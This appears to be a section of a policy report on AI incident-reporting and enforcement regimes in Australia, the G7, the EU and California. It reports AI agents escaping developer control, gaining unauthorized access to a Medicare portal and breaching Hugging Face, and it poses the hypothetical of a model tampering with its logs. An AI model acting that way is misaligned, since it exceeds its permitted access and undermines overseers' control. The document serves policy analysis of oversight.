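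### Australia's rogue AI proposal

Australia also relied on guidance until this year. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* lists ethics principles from 2019, a voluntary safety standard from 2024 and further guidance from October 2025. Johnson (2025) reported in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* that in December 2025 the government dropped the ten mandatory "guardrails" it had planned for AI.

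Australia changed course within eight months. On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a set of Australian Standards for AI, with legislation planned for early 2027 (Sinha and Maguire, 2026, *Australian PM announces national AI framework, legislation expected in 2027*). In September, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published a consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026). Most of it concerns data centers, including their use of energy and water. But the proposed rules could also require companies to report "rogue AI" incidents, as cmwlsn (2026) noted in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*. The newsletter writer was pleasantly surprised that the proposals covered frontier safety at all.

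In June, an OpenAI model gained unauthorized access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's universal health care system. After OpenAI reported this, the government commissioned a review. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that OpenAI had cooperated well since its first disclosure, but that the timing and method of that disclosure were "inadequate".

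The review also criticized the government, whose procedures for cyber incidents worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognize an AI model acting on its own. Officials were unsure how novel the event was, so they didn't consider its wider implications early on. A faster report from OpenAI might have helped less than it should have, because officials would still have treated the event as an ordinary intrusion.

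On 10 November, Albanese announced new duties for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia and a regulator that could impose significant penalties. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and rapidly notify the government of incidents. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and continuing disclosures about safety frameworks. A day later, it emerged that the government was also considering a criminal offense for companies that fail to take reasonable steps against harmful conduct by their models, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*.

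None of this is law yet. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but the one on reporting is only to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reports. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review itself creates no duty. The November announcement set no date for introducing the legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

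The recommended reports would cover "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", with no mention of injuries or a minimum loss. This could include the Medicare access, the Hugging Face breach and even the visa applications Anthropic's model filed. It could also include every lie a model tells in a laboratory test, which would produce more reports than officials could handle. Legislators will need a narrower definition, such as conduct that affects someone outside the company or gets past a security control.

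### The G7 reporting framework

Until more governments have such laws, officials abroad depend largely on information that companies volunteer. The main international scheme began under Japan's presidency of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies. In October 2023, the group published the Hiroshima Process code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental research and policy organization, opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025.

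A participating company answers a public questionnaire in seven parts:

1. How it identifies and evaluates risks.
2. How it manages them and protects its systems.
3. What it publishes about its models.
4. How it governs itself and handles incidents.
5. How it labels AI-generated content.
6. What safety research it funds.
7. How its work serves wider human interests.

The questions are about general practice. One covers how the company shares information about vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse with others, and a company can answer it fully without describing any incident.

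The twenty organizations that took part in the first round included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several Japanese companies such as NTT and Fujitsu, and a preparatory school. Meta and xAI did not take part. The OECD's analysis of the answers, published in September 2025, found that organizations used very different methods to assess risk and that, outside a few large companies, tools for tracing AI-generated content were still at an early stage. Companies that sell mainly to businesses tended to give information to their customers rather than the public.

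These answers are easier to compare than California's transparency reports because all participants respond to the same questions. But the OECD doesn't audit the answers, and companies face no penalty for answering vaguely or leaving the scheme. Averages are also hard to interpret because they combine answers from organizations as different as a school and a frontier developer.

### The Paris Call

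Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and promised outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's article *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

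A shared alert could warn other developers and governments about a weakness before it is fixed. The state laws don't require such a warning. If Microsoft learned that agents were escaping through software that many developers use, it could tell Anthropic and the French government at the same time.

But the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. The signatories therefore have no promise that any of the four will warn them about an incident. Because there is no deadline, a signatory could also finish a long internal investigation before alerting anyone and still claim to have kept its promise.

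### One incident, several reports

| Scheme | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Penalty | Linked guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: filing | Offering a covered AI service to the public | CAC, through its provincial offices | Warnings, suspension of the service, or penalties under other laws | GB/T 45654-2025 |
| China: incidents | "Relatively large" harm to a network or its data | CAC offices; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police | Penalties under cybersecurity and data laws | Official guide to grading incidents |
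| South Korea | A system above 10^26 operations that meets two further conditions | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won for disobeying an order, after the grace period | Ministry guidelines |
| Japan | A government inquiry | The government | None | Government AI guidelines |
| Australia (proposed) | An AI incident, not yet defined | The government | "Significant" penalties; criminal offense under consideration | Standards in preparation |
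| G7 framework | A company's decision to take part | OECD, which publishes the answers | None | Hiroshima Process code |
| Paris Call | A serious incident | Other signatories | None | None specified |

Suppose that in February 2027, an AI agent escapes its developer's control and damages hospital networks in Los Angeles, Berlin and Shanghai, and a patient in Los Angeles dies. The developer is a large American company that signed the EU code and the Paris Call, and it sells the model in California, New York and Illinois.

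The developer would have to send reports to four state offices and the AI Office in Brussels, with the first due in as little as two days. It would also have promised to alert the other signatories of the Paris Call. If Australia had passed its law by then, that law might require another report. South Korea would have no fixed deadline for a report, and the Japanese government could ask questions.

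The hospitals would have separate duties. The Shanghai hospital would have one to four hours to report, and the Berlin hospital would generally have 24 hours to send a first warning under EU cybersecurity rules. Both would probably have to report before they knew that an AI agent was responsible. The CAC might therefore hold the earliest record of the incident while the AI Office held the best explanation, with no agreed way to combine them.

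A developer could write the detailed European report first and shorten it for US states. It couldn't send the European report alone, because California's equivalence clause covers only federal rules. In February 2025, the OECD proposed a common format with 29 criteria for AI incident reports, which would simplify the paperwork if governments adopted it.

Countries that share a common form could still require reports of different events. If the agent had escaped and slightly damaged the networks without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to report it in California, while a broad Australian law could require a report within days. An international version of aviation's short list of reportable events would reduce this difference.

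## How reports are checked and the duties enforced

A developer can break a reporting duty by filing late, filing something false or filing nothing. Officials can notice some of these failures on their own, but will usually miss the others unless an employee, a victim or an auditor tells them.

| Failure | How officials could find out |
|---|---|
| No safety framework or transparency report | Visit the developer's website |
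| No internal-use summary | Check the filing schedule, although a developer that made no assessment may have nothing to send |
| Late incident report | Compare the filing date with the company's own alerts and messages |
| No incident report | Hear from a victim, an employee, an auditor or another government |
| False statement | Compare it with the test records, or test the model |

Cal OES can't distinguish a company that hides its incidents from one that has none. That helps explain why the committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan found it unclear in August 2026 whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The first annual report from Cal OES may show how many incidents companies reported, but it can't account for any they failed to report.

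Outsiders have caught several of the known failures. A watchdog group compared OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex with the company's framework, and Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own servers. Neither could read OpenAI's internal records, which would hold most of the evidence of a false or missing report.

### Independent audits

Illinois modeled its law on California's and New York's, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), but only Illinois requires outside audits. From 2028, an auditor with access to unredacted documents will check every year whether each large developer has substantially complied with the law and its own framework.

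Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a biological-weapons test on every new model before its engineers start using it. The auditor could ask for a list of the models used inside the company, with the dates each was first used and tested. If engineers began using a model on 3 March and nobody tested it until 20 March, the developer broke its promise. Its transparency report could leave this out even if everything in it were accurate. The auditor could also compare the alerts from the company's monitoring systems with the incidents it reported to the state.

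A yearly audit may find a lapse many months after it happened, when the developer has already replaced the model. The word "substantially" also leaves room to excuse small violations. The developer hires the auditor, who may want to be hired again, and financial auditing has the same conflict of interest. After Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect audit firms and banned the firms from selling many consulting services to companies they audit.

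In June 2026, Anthropic proposed terms for independent evaluation that go further than the Illinois audit. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, quotes them. The evaluator would have no financial interest in the developer. It would receive the unredacted risk report, access to the most capable models and answers to reasonable questions. It would then publish a review stating whether the redactions were appropriate and whether the evaluator disagreed with the developer's risk estimate, which an Illinois auditor doesn't have to judge.

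### Whistleblowers

Employees can report a problem before the next audit. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update anyone who uses it every month on the investigation, and inform their officers and directors of reports and investigations at least every quarter, which will make it hard for directors to claim later that they were not told.

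The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators narrowed it late and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. A July 2025 version also covered contractors. Their removal matters because companies often use outside specialists to look for dangerous behavior in new models.

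If an engineer who works on training speed sees that a model has tampered with its logs, SB 53 doesn't protect her for reporting it, because safety isn't part of her job. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be a violation of law. That would help if the company had failed to file a required report, but not if the behavior was dangerous but legal. Since SB 53 prohibits very little, much of what worries such an engineer may be legal, and neither law would protect her for reporting it.

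New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labor law covers more people than SB 53 does. The labor law protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has applied to violations of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It also covers contractors and former workers. The AI Office opened a confidential online channel for reporting violations in November 2025.

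### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office doesn't have to wait for a tip. Since August 2026, the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in several steps:

1. It can demand a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. An incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine.
2. If the documents aren't enough, or if the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can request access through the interface that customers use or by other technical means, including access to the source code.
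3. It can then require the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model.

If a provider reported that its model refuses 99% of dangerous biology questions, the Office could check by asking the model such questions itself. SB 53 gives California's officials no comparable right to test a model. The attorney general can subpoena documents, but they only show what the company chose to measure.

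These powers are only four months old. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply, so a case opened in August would probably not be finished by December. The best-documented contact between a provider and regulators so far began when OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach. Much of the Office's work may never become public, because the Commission has no reason to issue a decision if a provider changes its practices after a private conversation.

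### Penalties

The three states can fine only large developers. California can fine them up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. New York can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company that just exceeds the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. For the leading developers, it is almost nothing. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026:

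$1 million ÷ $17 billion ≈ 0.006%

At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Three percent of that quarter's revenue would be $510 million, and the EU calculates its limit from a full year's revenue.

California's total could be higher, because SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. If a developer skips a promised safeguard on five models, the attorney general could argue for five violations, or for one for each day the models ran without it. A company that left its framework off its website for 30 days could face the same dispute. Until a court decides such a case, it's unclear whether the maximum is $1 million or many times that.

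The state's penalties probably deter companies more through bad publicity than through the fines themselves. If delaying a model by a month to finish a safety test would cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, a $1 million penalty will not change its decision. The publicity might, especially if the company is trying to attract investors or business customers.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

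Attorney General Rob Bonta's November 2026 suit over the Hugging Face breach is the most important enforcement case so far. Its caption cites two laws much older than SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other lets public officials act against a public nuisance, traditionally something like a polluting factory that harms a whole community.

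The office of California Attorney General Bonta had announced its investigation of OpenAI in September, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI made deceptive promises and used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies.

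SB 53 requires a developer to follow only its published framework, so an allegation that it broke internal policies is not enough for a claim under the act. An SB 53 claim might still be raised in the case through the Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits over practices that violate other statutes.

The older laws offer the state stronger remedies. Boone reports that Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. SB 53, by contrast, provides for civil penalties. The Unfair Competition Law's own penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, but courts may count many violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. Under SB 53, the state would need at least 302 violations to reach that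 sum.

The nuisance claim is harder to predict. California courts have accepted such claims against manufacturers, including companies that promoted lead paint for use in homes. But lead paint was still in people's houses when the state's cities and counties sued, while OpenAI can argue that the attack is over and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. The state responds that the danger continues, and says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

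Few of those events would have met SB 53's threshold for an incident report. Attorney General Bonta learned of them after opening an investigation, and says he still doesn't have the details. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has shared information and worked constructively with Bonta's office.

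A court can order a company to answer a subpoena properly, but that takes time, and investigators have to know enough to ask the right questions. A reporting law with a lower threshold would have given the state at least a list of incidents to ask about.

At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm that its chatbot allegedly caused to children and other users.

### The free-speech objection

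Companies can challenge reporting duties as compelled speech, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts usually accept a requirement to disclose plain facts about a product, such as its ingredients, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. They are much stricter when the government makes a company express an opinion on a controversial subject.

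The leading case is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which concerned a 2022 California law, AB 587. The law required large social media companies to tell the attorney general twice a year whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories, and what they did about them. X Corp., which runs the social network X, sued. In September 2024, the federal appeals court for the western states held that requiring these reports probably violated the First Amendment. The court reasoned that a company that has to say what counts as hate speech is taking a position in a political argument, so the state needed a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored law. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce that part of AB 587.

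An August 2024 ruling, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, may be a bigger problem for frontier AI laws. The same court blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess how their services might harm children and give the assessments to the state on request. The state pointed out that the assessments would stay confidential, but the court thought the First Amendment still applied. SB 53's internal-use summaries are also confidential risk assessments.

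xAI raised similar arguments in December 2025 against AB 2013, the law on training data. It claimed that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague to follow. The state replied that AB 2013 requires only general, factual information about a commercial product, which helps customers judge what they are buying. In March 2026, a federal district judge refused to block the law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. That was a preliminary ruling rather than a final judgment on whether AB 2013 is constitutional.

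SB 53's requirements to report facts, such as a model's release date or the theft of its weights, would be easier to defend against such a challenge than its requirement to publish a safety framework. A framework contains a company's opinion about which risks are catastrophic and how much risk is acceptable. The state could respond that a model's ability to help make a nerve agent is a matter of physical safety, more like a drug's side effects than the definition of hate speech. It could add that companies choose their own thresholds and were publishing frameworks before any law required them to.

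This response seems strong for weapons and cyberattacks. It would be weaker if California extended its reports to manipulation or misinformation, where a company would have to take a position on political speech. Requiring a company to let an evaluator run tests could be easier to defend than requiring it to write about risk, because a testing requirement mostly regulates what the company does.

### From disclosure to required standards

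By September 2026, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thought the law was too weak. He said Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier SB 1047, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). California has since begun to revive two of SB 1047's main ideas, independent audits and the ability to shut a model down.

Newsom signed two laws that month to build up a profession of AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry for auditors who check whether AI systems comply with California law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 sets up a way to certify "independent verification organizations" that have enough expertise to assess a model's safety and recommend improvements. On 18 September, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which cites both laws and requires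 agencies to put them into effect quickly.

When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed SB 813 in July, the bill gave the standard-setting work to a commission with seven members. Two would come from companies that develop or use AI. The others would be an academic safety expert, representatives of civil society and of workers, the attorney general, and the president of the state's accountancy board. The state would have until 1 July 2027 to establish the commission, which would write two kinds of standard:

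- A minimum compliance standard covers whether a system meets California law. An auditor could use one to check whether a developer had followed SB 53.
- An advanced safety standard covers whether a system substantially exceeds the legal minimum, including whether its remaining risk is appropriate for its purpose and foreseeable misuse. Only a verification organization would have the state's recognition as an expert in this.

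Under that version of the bill, failing to meet a standard would not by itself make anyone liable, and developers did not have to hire an auditor. AI safety groups supported the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it.

On 18 November, California published recommendations that would make standards and testing compulsory. The Government Operations Agency wrote them with Cal OES and four outside experts, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

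| | SB 53 | November recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own | The state sets a baseline for all AI companies |
| Outside testing | Large developers disclose how far they used it | Required during training, development and deployment |
| Incidents | Mostly those that cause injury or great damage | Broader reporting |
| Shutdown | No requirement | Companies need a verified way to shut models down; the state can order it in an emergency |
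| Recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input | Not a listed risk | The state can cap its development and use |

Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### AB 1 and evaluators inside companies

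Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the main bill, AB 1, on 7 December. Her office's page, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), lists the advocacy groups Secure AI Project and Encode AI as co-sponsors. Bonta's justice department is also a co-sponsor, so the office that enforces SB 53 is backing the bill that would replace it.

According to *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the bill's text, AB 1 would rewrite SB 53 and place "embedded evaluators" inside frontier companies. The bill would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, strengthen enforcement and lower the compute threshold to the EU's figure of 10^25 operations. A model trained with 7.2 × 10^25 operations, which SB 53 doesn't cover, would then count as a frontier model.

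A second bill, SB 27, goes further by limiting the share of its computing power that a company can use for AI research, and possibly how fast its models improve. Another would impose a moratorium.

The best argument for embedded evaluators is that they can notice problems sooner than annual auditors. OpenAI allegedly missed warning signs for weeks before the Hugging Face attack. An annual auditor might not have learned of them until the following year, while an on-site evaluator could have seen the alerts and asked about them the same day. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, who can enter the control room without waiting for the operator to file a report.

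Embedded evaluators would also reduce reliance on voluntary access. An evaluator with a legal right to be there could refuse limits like those METR and Redwood Research accepted when they investigated the Hugging Face attack.

Some developers now accept the principle of mandatory outside testing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that frontier models should undergo it, as airplanes do, and that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail. In 2024, the company had said it wasn't yet obvious what standards a testing regime should use. Several OpenAI employees have also welcomed AB 1. Mowshowitz points out that the main restrictions would apply only to frontier companies, which counters a possible suspicion that large developers want rules their smaller rivals can't afford.

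The most practical objection is that there may not be enough evaluators. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) also concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Evaluation is slow. One METR researcher spent three weeks testing only part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security. If 15 companies each needed a team of six, California would have to find 90 people who understand frontier models and don't work for a frontier company. Illinois and the companies that signed the White House Accord also need auditors from the same small field.

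News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes lawmakers as still learning what evaluators do and where the job can go wrong. If California requires evaluators before it can train or certify enough of them, companies may get inexperienced people who approve whatever they see. The state could start with the few largest developers and add others as the registry grows, but smaller developers might then go unchecked while their models became more dangerous.

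People who work inside a company for years may also come to share its point of view, or hope for a job there. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits inspectors to seven years at one plant partly for this reason. AI companies can offer very high salaries, so California may need shorter postings and a waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have examined. Each evaluator also adds to the risk that someone could leak a company's secrets or that a hacker could steal an evaluator's account.

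Federal law could block California's proposed testing rules. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in Congress, would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Its sponsors have not formally introduced it. If it passed as written, California might have a registry of auditors but no power to make frontier developers let them in.
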